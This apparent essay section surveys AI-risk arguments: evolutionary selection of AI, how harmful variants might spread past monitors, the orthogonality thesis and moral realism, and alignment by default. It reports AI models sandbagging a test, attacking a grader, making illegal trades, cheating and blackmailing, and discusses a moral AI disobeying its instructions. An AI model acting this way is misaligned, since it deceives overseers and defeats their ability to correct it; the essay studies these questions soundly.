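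The surroundings therefore gradually change into what machines need. Suppose damp air corrodes the assistants' circuits, and one assistant picks up a faulty update that keeps its house slightly too dry for the family. That assistant lasts longer than the others, so more new assistants inherit its software. After many such changes, the houses suit the assistants better than the families, though no assistant planned this. The lack of planning distinguishes the argument from the more familiar worry that an AI would deliberately seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

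Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years to wipe out life across whole ecosystems. Ellen supports this by noting that machines can copy code almost instantly and produce hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve quickly, but they don't establish the 500-year estimate.

The physical premises are largely true, but they aren't enough to prove the argument's conclusion. People already work in chip factories that contain deadly processes, and machines could do their dirtiest work away from the Earth. Ellen replies that a population of machines can't decide to leave, any more than an invasive species in Australia can, and that those that stayed behind would multiply. The argument therefore depends on its premises about evolution and control.

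### Competition between companies

Hendrycks (2023) makes a better-known evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He imagines companies giving AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and sometimes makes more money, so other companies copy it. After months in which their agents need no correction, the companies also stop checking what the agents do. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines as having traits that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense.

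In Hendrycks's argument, companies and armies select the AI that helps them beat their rivals, which could happen even with systems that depend on people for every spare part. Landry's argument concerns machines that no longer need people at all, where selection favors whatever makes hardware last and multiply. Hendrycks thinks that better-designed motivations, constraints on what agents may do, and institutions that reward cooperation could counteract the selection pressure. Will Petillo (2024), in *Substrate Needs Convergence*, explains that on Landry's theory nothing could, so the only way to be safe is never to build such machines.

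### Who does the breeding?

Both arguments assume that natural selection will act on AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variations affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit them. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, some do better than others, and new systems keep features of successful old ones.

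Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept this but reply that the conditions are minimal. Dogs meet them too, and people have bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. AI developers can likewise choose which systems to copy, redesign them from scratch, and borrow features from unrelated ones, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. If families stop buying assistants that lie to them, competition favors honest ones.

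The comparison with animal breeding is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but selective breeding would protect an AI's owners better than anyone else. A guard dog obeys its owner and bites the neighbours, and a company might willingly breed an agent that is loyal to the company and deceives its customers. Breeders also select only for traits they can observe.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human supervision. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a recent paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. By definition, humans don't control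 the reproduction of Landry's machines. But if the machines start out aligned, they could act as breeders themselves and decide which of their own variants to copy, though it is unclear whether they could keep doing so.

### When does a variant spread?

Suppose there are a million assistants, and each normally builds one replacement a year. A harmful variant leaves a fraction s more copies than the others, and checks remove a fraction c of the variants each year. As long as the variant is rare, its numbers are multiplied each year by

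R = (1 + s) × (1 − c)

The variant spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With a 10% advantage in copying (s = 0.1) and checks that remove 5% of variants a year, R is 1.045, and a single variant would make up half the population after about 314 years. If the checks remove 20%, R is 0.88, and even if a new variant appeared every year, only about eight of the million assistants would be variants at any time. The checks can be far from perfect as long as they remove variants faster than the variants multiply, which here means catching more than about 9% a year.

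More faithful copying doesn't change R, but it delays the first variant. At a million copies a year, a harmful change appears about once a year if one copy in a million contains one, and about once in a million years if one in a trillion does. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of about one in 100,000 letters when living cells first copy DNA, and at most one in ten billion after proofreading and repair. Computers can copy far more accurately than cells by comparing copies with the original.

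Ellen's best argument is that error correction itself selects for variants it can't detect. Suppose checks catch 99.9% of harmful variants immediately and never detect the rest. For a variant they miss, c in the formula is zero and R is 1.1, so the variant reaches half the population in about 145 years. Faithful copying makes things worse because it preserves the variant along with everything else. The average success rate of the checks is therefore a poor guide to safety.

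But a variant can't take over without becoming common, and that makes it easier to notice. A monitor that finds nothing wrong with the software could still detect that half the houses have become too dry. The machines could also stop variants from being passed on by giving every new assistant its software from a sealed master copy, never from another assistant. A variant that arises in one house would then have no descendants, however hard it is to detect. But assistants also couldn't pass on anything useful they had learned unless somebody added it to the master copy.

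### Must correction lose in the end?

The key premise of Landry's argument is that a superintelligence would need more control to preserve its goals than any system could have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo's nine-step version of the argument, states this premise most clearly but does not prove it. Ellen agrees that it is the main point in dispute.

In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic objected that small errors needn't build up, because engineers can use extra resources for backups that cancel them out. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, similarly said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that error-prone processes can be combined into a much more reliable one if their error rate is below some threshold. For example, if three monitors vote and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.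 If each is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%.

Ellen accepts that computers can reliably correct individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. But a learning machine is meant to change, so comparing a new version with the old one shows every difference without showing which ones are harmful. Ellen adds that as a system gains components, the number of ways they can interact grows exponentially. Landry argues that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and gives the example of the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier disasters had already led to tighter controls.

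Another commenter, Dakara, proposed dividing the AI into a hundred parts that must all agree before it acts. Only one part would learn anything new at a time, and if it proposed something terrible, the other 99 would delete and replace it. This would prevent a single corrupted part from taking over, but the 99 may be unable to judge a proposal that depends on knowledge they lack. If they all acquire that knowledge from the same source, it may corrupt them all.

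Petillo replied to Dakara that a more intelligent system is also more complex, and that its complexity outgrows its ability to control itself. He admitted that this depends on mathematics he doesn't understand well enough to explain. Until somebody supplies that mathematics, the claim is a conjecture. His post compares the world to three bodies orbiting one another, where even a tiny error in a forecast grows exponentially. But control doesn't always need a long forecast. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by responding to each change in temperature.

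Critics also argue that a coordinated AI civilisation could refuse to take over the Earth. One pointed to India, where most Hindus have never accepted eating cows, although cows would be a convenient source of meat. Ellen answered that people and cows need nearly the same environment, while machines and people don't, and that virtually every machine would have to restrain itself, since even a small group that didn't could grow until it killed everyone. Ellen is right that the needs differ, but restraint doesn't have to be nearly universal, because the machines that restrain themselves can remove the others, and they will succeed as long as R stays below 1.

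One commenter suspected that the argument depends on unlimited time, over which almost any fixed risk becomes a certainty. Petillo denied this. Over Landry's 500-year timeframe, a one-in-a-million annual chance that correction fails permanently adds up to only about 0.05%, while a 1% annual chance adds up to more than 99%. Landry would have to show that the risk can't be kept low, and the fact that every control system is incomplete doesn't show that.

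### Predicting a superior mind

A system that produces its own successors has to predict what they will do, as do the people who build the first system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem and consider it more fundamental than alignment. They argue that to know a system is aligned, we have to know whether its behaviour will tend to produce acceptable outcomes. Appealing to the system's goals doesn't remove this difficulty. If "the rabbit likes carrots" only means that the rabbit tends to eat them, we learn its goals by predicting its behaviour. If goals are something a system picks up in training, we may misread them, as happened with a video game agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Engineers would solve the problem by writing goals directly into a machine, but today's most capable systems don't have goals of this kind.

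They also suspect that the prediction problem is insoluble, for the following reason:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system will behave safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance.
3. So no such procedure exists.

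Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument rules out only certainty. People can often predict with high probability what they will decide, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Certainty is sometimes possible too, because a decision doesn't always affect the outcome. If the front door has a lock that only a parent can open, the family can be sure that the assistant won't open it, whatever it decides. This is a counterexample to the second premise, which assumes that predicting safety requires predicting the deliberation.

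People can also predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. When a grandmaster plays a beginner, the audience knows who will win even though nobody watching could name the grandmaster's next ten moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the same point using AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They reply that expecting AlphaGo to win is still a prediction, and that it depends on knowing that the program is trying to win.

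They are right about that, and the example also suggests what happens if the goal is wrong, since the beginner can be just as sure of losing. But we know AlphaGo's goal from how its designers trained it and how it plays, even though we can't play as well ourselves. So greater intelligence doesn't in itself make a system's goal unknowable. The problem of underdetermination remains, and tests alone can't solve it.

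One response to *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter version of the argument, was that most alignment researchers gave up on guarantees long ago. Kuhn answered that they should become even more pessimistic once they see that alignment requires prediction. That follows only for people who had assumed that giving a system good values would make prediction unnecessary. Kuhn also compares AI to fire, which people made useful by confining it to particular tasks. Confining AI in the same way is sensible even if prediction is difficult rather than impossible.

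### Keeping the copies faithful

The most direct precaution is to limit self-replication. Machines could repair themselves but would need a person's approval to build more machines or to install their software on new ones. Chip factories are a good place to enforce this, because there are few of them and every new machine needs chips. As long as people run an essential step in making parts, machines that harm people also endanger their own supply.

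Researchers can also measure how much a system's goals change over repeated copying. They could put a system through a thousand rounds of learning, updating and copying in a simulation, then give the first and last versions the same household dilemmas. In half the trials, each version would inherit from the one before it. In the other half, each would start from a sealed master copy and receive only approved changes. Comparing the two sets of trials would show how much drift and how much useful learning the master copy prevents.

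Researchers could test Ellen's claim about hidden variants in the same way. They could release variants that copy themselves slightly faster than the rest, let an imperfect monitor remove the ones it catches, and see whether the survivors become harder to detect. They could then add a second monitor that works differently. If it misses the same variants as the first, adding more monitors of those kinds would help little.

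Any of these safeguards could decay over decades, as the company that built them closes and the engineers who understood them retire. Somebody has to keep the master copy readable, replace the monitors and remember what they were for. Every few years, operators could shut down part of the system as a drill, restore it from the master copy, and check that it still works.

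## Would a superintelligence be moral without being trained to be?

Master copies, monitors and drills are meant to keep machines pursuing the goals people gave them. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it, those precautions and the machine's original goals would matter much less. For example, the assistant that cares only about the electricity bill would eventually realise that the family's health matters more and turn the heating back on.

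### Bostrom's thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be moral. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

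The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act, which would support the thesis. The assistant could believe that cold houses make people ill and still leave the heating off, because it has no desire for the family to be well. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

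Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom argues that the man could still be brilliant at planning, and that this ability would make a machine with strange goals powerful.

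The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have immoral goals, not that it probably will. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people infer the second claim from the first and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That criticism is fair, but the weaker claim is enough to refute anyone who says that a superintelligence is bound to be moral.

### Why keep a bad goal?

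Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why an agent that can examine its goals usually wouldn't change them. Suppose an assistant whose only goal is to keep a family's heating bill low asks whether it would be better to care about the family instead. It can only judge "better" by the effect on the bill. Caring about the family would lead it to use more heating, so it keeps the goal it has. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants their team to win and therefore has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

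An AI may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that orders a paperclip maximiser to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because that produces more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it. But these agents change their goals as part of a bargain, not because they have discovered a moral truth, and a threat could just as easily make a kind machine cruel.

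### Does intelligence include moral reasoning?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent agent can also reconsider what it is doing, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that having fun matters more than winning and loses on purpose.

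A Go program that realises it can't win if somebody turns it off is already reasoning about more than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program should be able to think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances" but never "some things are more important than winning at Go".

Häggström answers that a Go program could think both that the moon is made of green cheese and that some things are more important than winning at Go, but wouldn't necessarily accept both. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept the first, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. Whether the program accepts the second depends on what "important" means. If it means "helpful for winning at Go", nothing is more important than winning. If it means "good for reducing suffering", the program may agree that many things are more important and still keep playing, because it doesn't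 care about suffering. Häggström concedes that this answer fails if there are moral truths that motivate every mind that understands them.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to the rest of the world may depend on each other. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. An immoral superintelligence would then be unlikely, which would be very good news, but it would still be possible, so Railton's view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

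The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence and morality are linked, since many of the scientists who fled the Nazis were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong. Intelligent people also have ordinary human emotions, which a machine may lack.

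In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung objects that both arguments rest on a confusion between understanding morality and caring about it. A superintelligence might answer the question "What ought I to do?" better than anyone else, and write superb ethics papers, without wanting to act on its conclusions. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn particular abilities.

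*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) comes close to arguing that a superintelligence would be moral without being trained to be. It argues that living things evolved knowledge and values together, because both help them survive, and that their values determine what they pay attention to. Without such a filter, a mind would face the "frame problem" of having far too many possibilities to consider. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen concludes that a machine that pursued only one goal could never evaluate enough plans to be a serious threat.

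But a filter for relevance doesn't have to be a moral one. A wolf's values draw its attention to the weakest deer. AlphaGo also copes with a game that has far more possible sequences than chess, by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. Everything it "values" serves a single goal, and it beats the best human players. The real world is messier than a Go board, so a single-minded planner may well struggle there, but that would make it less capable rather than kinder. (Heylighen's other argument, that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, is about their training rather than about intelligence as such.)

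### People do change their goals

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people sometimes reconsider their goals, change them and act on the new ones. If people can do this, a superintelligence should be able to do it too.

The first of Dung's two replies is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply because they still feel hungry but put a principle ahead of their hunger. A machine might or might not be able to put a principle ahead of its original goal in the same way.

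The second reply is that people and AI systems may be different. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward, and a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward, including points for driving a boat in circles. Its skill therefore doesn't determine its goal. This is good evidence about game-playing systems, but Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any reward. The reward doesn't always determine the goal either, since the agent rewarded for collecting the coin learned to run to the right instead.

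Häggström suggests that people are flexible because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained network could be just as unclear about its own. It would then have no single standard for protecting its present goals, and reflection might change it a great deal. But reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusions, since it has made some people pacifists and others revolutionaries. An AI assistant that cares a lot about thrift and a little about kindness might resolve a conflict between the two by dropping kindness.

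### From moral truth to moral machines

Häggström has also raised a more serious challenge to the orthogonality thesis, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). It relies on three views from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is and how we could know about it:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. (Moral realism)
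2. A superintelligence would know these truths. (Moral knowledge)
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (Motivational internalism)
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

The argument is valid, but to get from 4 to a machine that acts morally, the machine's moral motivation has to be stronger than all its other motives. Internalism has stronger and weaker versions, and *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2014) defines the simple version as requiring only that the person is motivated "at least to some extent".

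| Version of internalism | What a sincere moral judgement brings | What follows for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Some motivation | It is reluctant to freeze the family, but may do it to save money |
| Conditional | Motivation, if the agent is (for example) psychologically normal or fully rational | Nothing, unless it meets the condition |
| Overriding | Motivation that defeats every other motive | It turns the heating on |

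Häggström calls the combination of realism, knowledge and the overriding kind of internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts that it is true. He admits that if it were true, his case for the stability of bad goals would mostly fail.

A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a less demanding version. It argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so a superintelligence is likely to be moral. One commenter objected that several tendencies in a row don't make the conclusion likely. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 34%.

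The post also suggests that an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to pursue it. If being rational includes responding to such reasons, the man who ignores future Tuesdays isn't rational, but he may still be extremely intelligent. To assume that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense is therefore to assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

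People who believe in moral truth often compare it with mathematics. Nobody discovers either by experiment, and a superintelligence would surely be good at mathematics, so it might discover moral truths too. However, an agent with false mathematical beliefs will sooner or later encounter a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing. An assistant that believes only the electricity bill matters may never encounter a similar problem, so it is less clear what would correct it.

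### The amoralist

Philosophers have long argued about whether internalism can be true when some people seem not to care about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist" as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. For example, a professor of ethics might give excellent advice, agree that stealing from the department is wrong, and steal from it without hesitation. Externalists, who think that moral judgement doesn't necessarily motivate, say that the professor sincerely believes stealing is wrong but doesn't care.

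Internalists can accept that such professors exist. They say that the professor isn't really judging that stealing is wrong, but is using "wrong" to mean something like "what other people call wrong", or lacks a full grasp of the concept. Dung points out that they can say the same about a machine. If a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung notes is "not comforting".

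On this reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it can't make anybody behave better. If I call people my friends only when they help me in a crisis, all my friends will be helpful by definition, but my acquaintances won't become any more helpful.

The reply also affects the second premise of Häggström's argument. If judging an act to be wrong requires being motivated to avoid it, then a superintelligence can't acquire moral knowledge just by becoming better informed. It would also have to start caring, and its intelligence doesn't guarantee that. A machine without moral knowledge could still predict what people will say about right and wrong, and outwit them. A defender could insist that such a machine isn't superintelligent, since it falls short of humans in an important respect, but that changes only what we call it.

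The argument therefore depends on the premise that moral judgement, of a kind that intelligence alone can produce, brings overriding motivation in any mind. Müller and Cannon need much the same premise to conclude that a machine that sees its goal is bad would give it up. Weakness of will already counts against the premise in people, who often do what they sincerely think is wrong. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might find moral truths for themselves, but insists that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

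### What metaethicists believe

Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Slightly more accepted or leaned towards externalism (44.80%) than internalism (41.18%). Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 228 respondents specialised in metaethics.

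Multiplying the first two percentages doesn't show that Häggström's argument has about a 27% chance of being sound. A view held by 65% of experts doesn't necessarily have a 65% chance of being true. The survey also had no questions about moral knowledge, or about whether moral motivation overrides every other motive in every possible mind, which is a much stronger claim than most internalists make.

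The multiplication also doesn't show how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism, because it assumes that the two views are independent. The survey totals are consistent with any overlap from about 7% to about 41%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the true figure is below 27%. This is plausible, because if moral claims describe facts that exist whatever anyone feels, as claims about the age of the Earth do, it seems possible to know them and not care. People who sincerely make moral claims would be expected to feel motivated by them if those claims instead express attitudes, as some anti-realists believe. The views that best explain internalism therefore tend to conflict with realism, and Häggström's argument needs both internalism and realism.

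Opinion among philosophers has also moved away from internalism. In the survey comparison published by PhilPeople, weighted support for internalism fell from about 39% in 2009 to 37% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from about 37% to 41%. Internalists often appeal to what ordinary people would say about cases like the professor, but Strandberg and Björklund found in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* that laypeople's intuitions gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of the view.

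Evolutionary debunking arguments also challenge the moral-knowledge premise. They hold that natural selection gave people moral beliefs that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that this creates problems for both stating and solving the alignment problem. A machine that learned morality from people might copy their errors, while one that ignored human opinion would need other evidence.

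None of this refutes the argument, and Häggström thinks it deserves some probability. That probability lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence but does not eliminate it, so the argument is a poor reason to forgo precautions.

### Would it keep a conscience it could delete?

Morality might also arise in machines even if there is no independent moral truth. Sekatskaya compares this to convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Any species that lives in groups needs something like a rule against killing its own members, so machines that have to cooperate might adopt similar rules. But such a rule protects only the group's members. Machines might respect one another and give people no more consideration than people give ants, especially once the machines no longer gain from cooperating with us.

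A superintelligence might also be able to delete whatever moral sense it had. Sekatskaya answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Most of us would refuse it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. A machine that truly identified with its concern for people would likewise refuse to delete that concern. Sekatskaya thinks it could do so only if people stopped controlling it by force and granted it rights.

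The example is convincing, but it repeats Häggström's argument about paperclips. A machine that cares only about paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it love babies. The thought experiment gives us reason to expect good values to last once a machine has them, but no reason to expect intelligence to produce them. It also makes the values a machine starts with more important.

### Moral but misaligned

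Suppose all these objections fail and a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. Sekatskaya concludes that it would do so whether or not its designers wanted it to. It would be obliged to disobey any instructions that conflicted with morality. A slave-owner in 1800 would have considered a perfectly moral assistant hopelessly misaligned, and some of our own instructions may look just as bad to a better moral judge. Sekatskaya suspects that one of them is the demand that AI systems regard themselves as mere tools.

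Morality might also require more of us than we want to give. A moral household assistant could send the family's holiday savings to people who are starving. Bostrom discusses a far more extreme possibility, which Häggström retells. If the true morality requires only that there be as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, a superintelligence should turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so it would kill us all. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and giving up the other hundred billion or so galaxies to hedonium.

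Müller and Cannon accept that human extinction could turn out to be the morally best outcome, but doubt that we should then call it a "risk". Dung adds that in that case we probably ought not to resist it. Even if they are right, this is far from showing that nobody needs to work on alignment. The argument could show that only if the alignment target is the moral truth, whatever that turns out to be. If the target is what the developers intend, or what is good for users, a perfectly moral machine could still be misaligned.

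### Knowing better and doing better

Researchers can investigate whether the systems they train have moral competence without moral motivation. They could ask a system which of two actions is right, then give it a realistic task in which the wrong one earns more reward, and measure how often it does what it said was wrong. Heylighen notes that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general, but good answers to dilemmas are evidence only of competence. If Railton is right, the gap between answers and actions should narrow in more capable systems, even without extra moral training. If greater intelligence improves only the answers, the gap could stay the same or widen.

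A more direct test of Railton's idea would be to train a contained copy of a system to ignore people's interests and see whether it gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as planning a journey or fixing a bug. If its other abilities get much worse, moral sensitivity may be hard to separate from intelligence. If they don't, somebody could, by accident or on purpose, build a capable system that lacks moral sensitivity.

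Developers also have to decide how much room to leave for moral learning. Fixing a system's values permanently would lock in the developers' mistakes, but a system free to revise its values may reason its way to something terrible. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures reflection as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a path could end almost anywhere, whereas if the Tall Order is true, every path leads to the same place. There may also be a moderate number of possible endpoints, in which case developers would need to give the system initial goals from which reflection leads to a good one.

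Researchers could test whether reflection leads systems to the same values by giving copies of a system different values, letting them reflect and argue for a long time, and comparing the results. The copies might agree only because they had all learned from the same books, so the experiment would be more informative with systems trained on very different material. In the meantime, a system that thinks it has found a moral mistake could explain its reasons, propose a change, and let people decide whether to adopt it.

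## Does ordinary training already produce aligned systems?

Intelligence alone may not give a machine good values, but the human writing that language models learn from might, since much of it is about how people should treat each other. Alignment by default is the view that this writing and ordinary human feedback are largely enough to give a model good values. On this view, the assistants families buy are unlikely to care only about the electricity bill.

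### Norms that come with the language

Harry Law, in Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), argues that the people who gave the classic warnings about AI expected developers to write down an objective and build something that pursued it relentlessly, ignoring whatever they had forgotten to include. Developers instead trained networks to predict text. To predict how a quarrel about a broken promise continues, a model has to represent that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation calls for a reply, and that an excuse concedes that a standard applies. Law doubts that a model can learn what words mean without also learning such norms, because meaning depends on how people use words.

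On this view, later training selects among kinds of behaviour the model has already learned. A base model, which has had only pretraining, can continue a text as a helpful assistant or as a con artist, and feedback trains it to usually continue as the assistant. Law accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract, but thinks we should expect systems built this way to be at least partly aligned.

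According to Law, two findings would refute this. The first is that changing how a prompt is framed makes base models no more or less inclined towards human behaviour, which would suggest that pretraining teaches them no norms. The second is that developers can align an agent just as easily when its training includes no language, human demonstrations or human reward signals.

Neither is likely to happen. Base models respond to how people frame a prompt, and an agent that had never encountered language wouldn't understand a request. Law's view will therefore probably survive both tests, but they only test whether pretraining supplies the concepts that later training needs. A model could have those concepts and still not act on the good ones. Law considers a similar objection, that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't therefore a saint, and answers that the actor has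 still learned what makes later training work. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks pretraining contributes nothing, but developers still have to choose which role the model plays.

Law also explains why models sometimes behave badly. They "inherit all of us", in Law's words, including the corner-cutting. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its new Mythos model had apparently underperformed on one test to look less suspicious, and had tried to attack another model that was grading its work. Law compares this to what desperate professionals do, and recommends remedies that work on people, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting partial failure. The comparison makes the failures easier to understand, but not necessarily less serious, since people under pressure also commit crimes such as embezzlement.

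### Is intent alignment already here?

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) makes the bolder claim, with some stated doubt, that intent alignment is basically happening, meaning that models do what their developers intend. Developers keep adding reinforcement learning, and the models keep getting better at following intentions instead of developing strange goals of their own.

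One piece of evidence is an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader under pressure made an illegal insider trade. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. The rate of such trades was nearly 0% when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged them and nearly 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged them. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity and used it to penalise lies during training. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detector to keep the model from learning to evade it.

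Garriga-Alonso adds that models reward-hack less than one would expect, admit it when asked, and have never been seen planning to take over the world in the reasoning they write before answering. Each aligned model could also help supervise the next. Garriga-Alonso concludes that present tools will probably suffice, but still wants developers to do "all the obvious things for alignment". On this view, alignment work is still necessary but doesn't need a breakthrough.

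The trading result is good evidence that models follow clear instructions, at least in that setting. It is weaker evidence about what they do by default, when nobody has thought to give an instruction. The lie detector is a remedy that someone has to add deliberately. Garriga-Alonso also reports FAR AI research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to make models safer in this way.

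### Human failings or alien ones?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that training gives an AI a tangle of alien drives that happen to produce good behaviour for now. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no evidence for this. The book's online appendix lists models that blackmailed, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler, but people do all of these things too.

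Their deeper complaint is that no observation could count against the theory. Its proponents can attribute a model's bad behavior to alien drives and its good behavior to having merely learned to act nice. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but we don't take that possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

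We trust the colleague because we know a lot about colleagues, and very few are poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a point that a model's friendliness is weak evidence when its developers trained it until it was friendly. But weak evidence is still evidence, and a theory that predicts hidden hostility should become less credible as models gain new tools and powers without showing hostility.

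Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's comparison with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented contraception. Evolution could adjust only the genome, they say, whereas training adjusts every parameter in the network. They think training is more like the way a child learns from a culture. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This example is less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants who had learned to condemn interest still devised contracts that disguised it.

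Finally, they expect AI to become safer as cars and planes did, through repeated use and repair. There is a wide range of power between a powerless system and one that can easily take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle. They credit the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to OpenAI finding and fixing problems along the way. If so, today's models behave well partly because of alignment work, and their good behaviour is a poor reason to do less of that work.

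### Better stories about AI

If models learn norms from text, changing the text should change the norms. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

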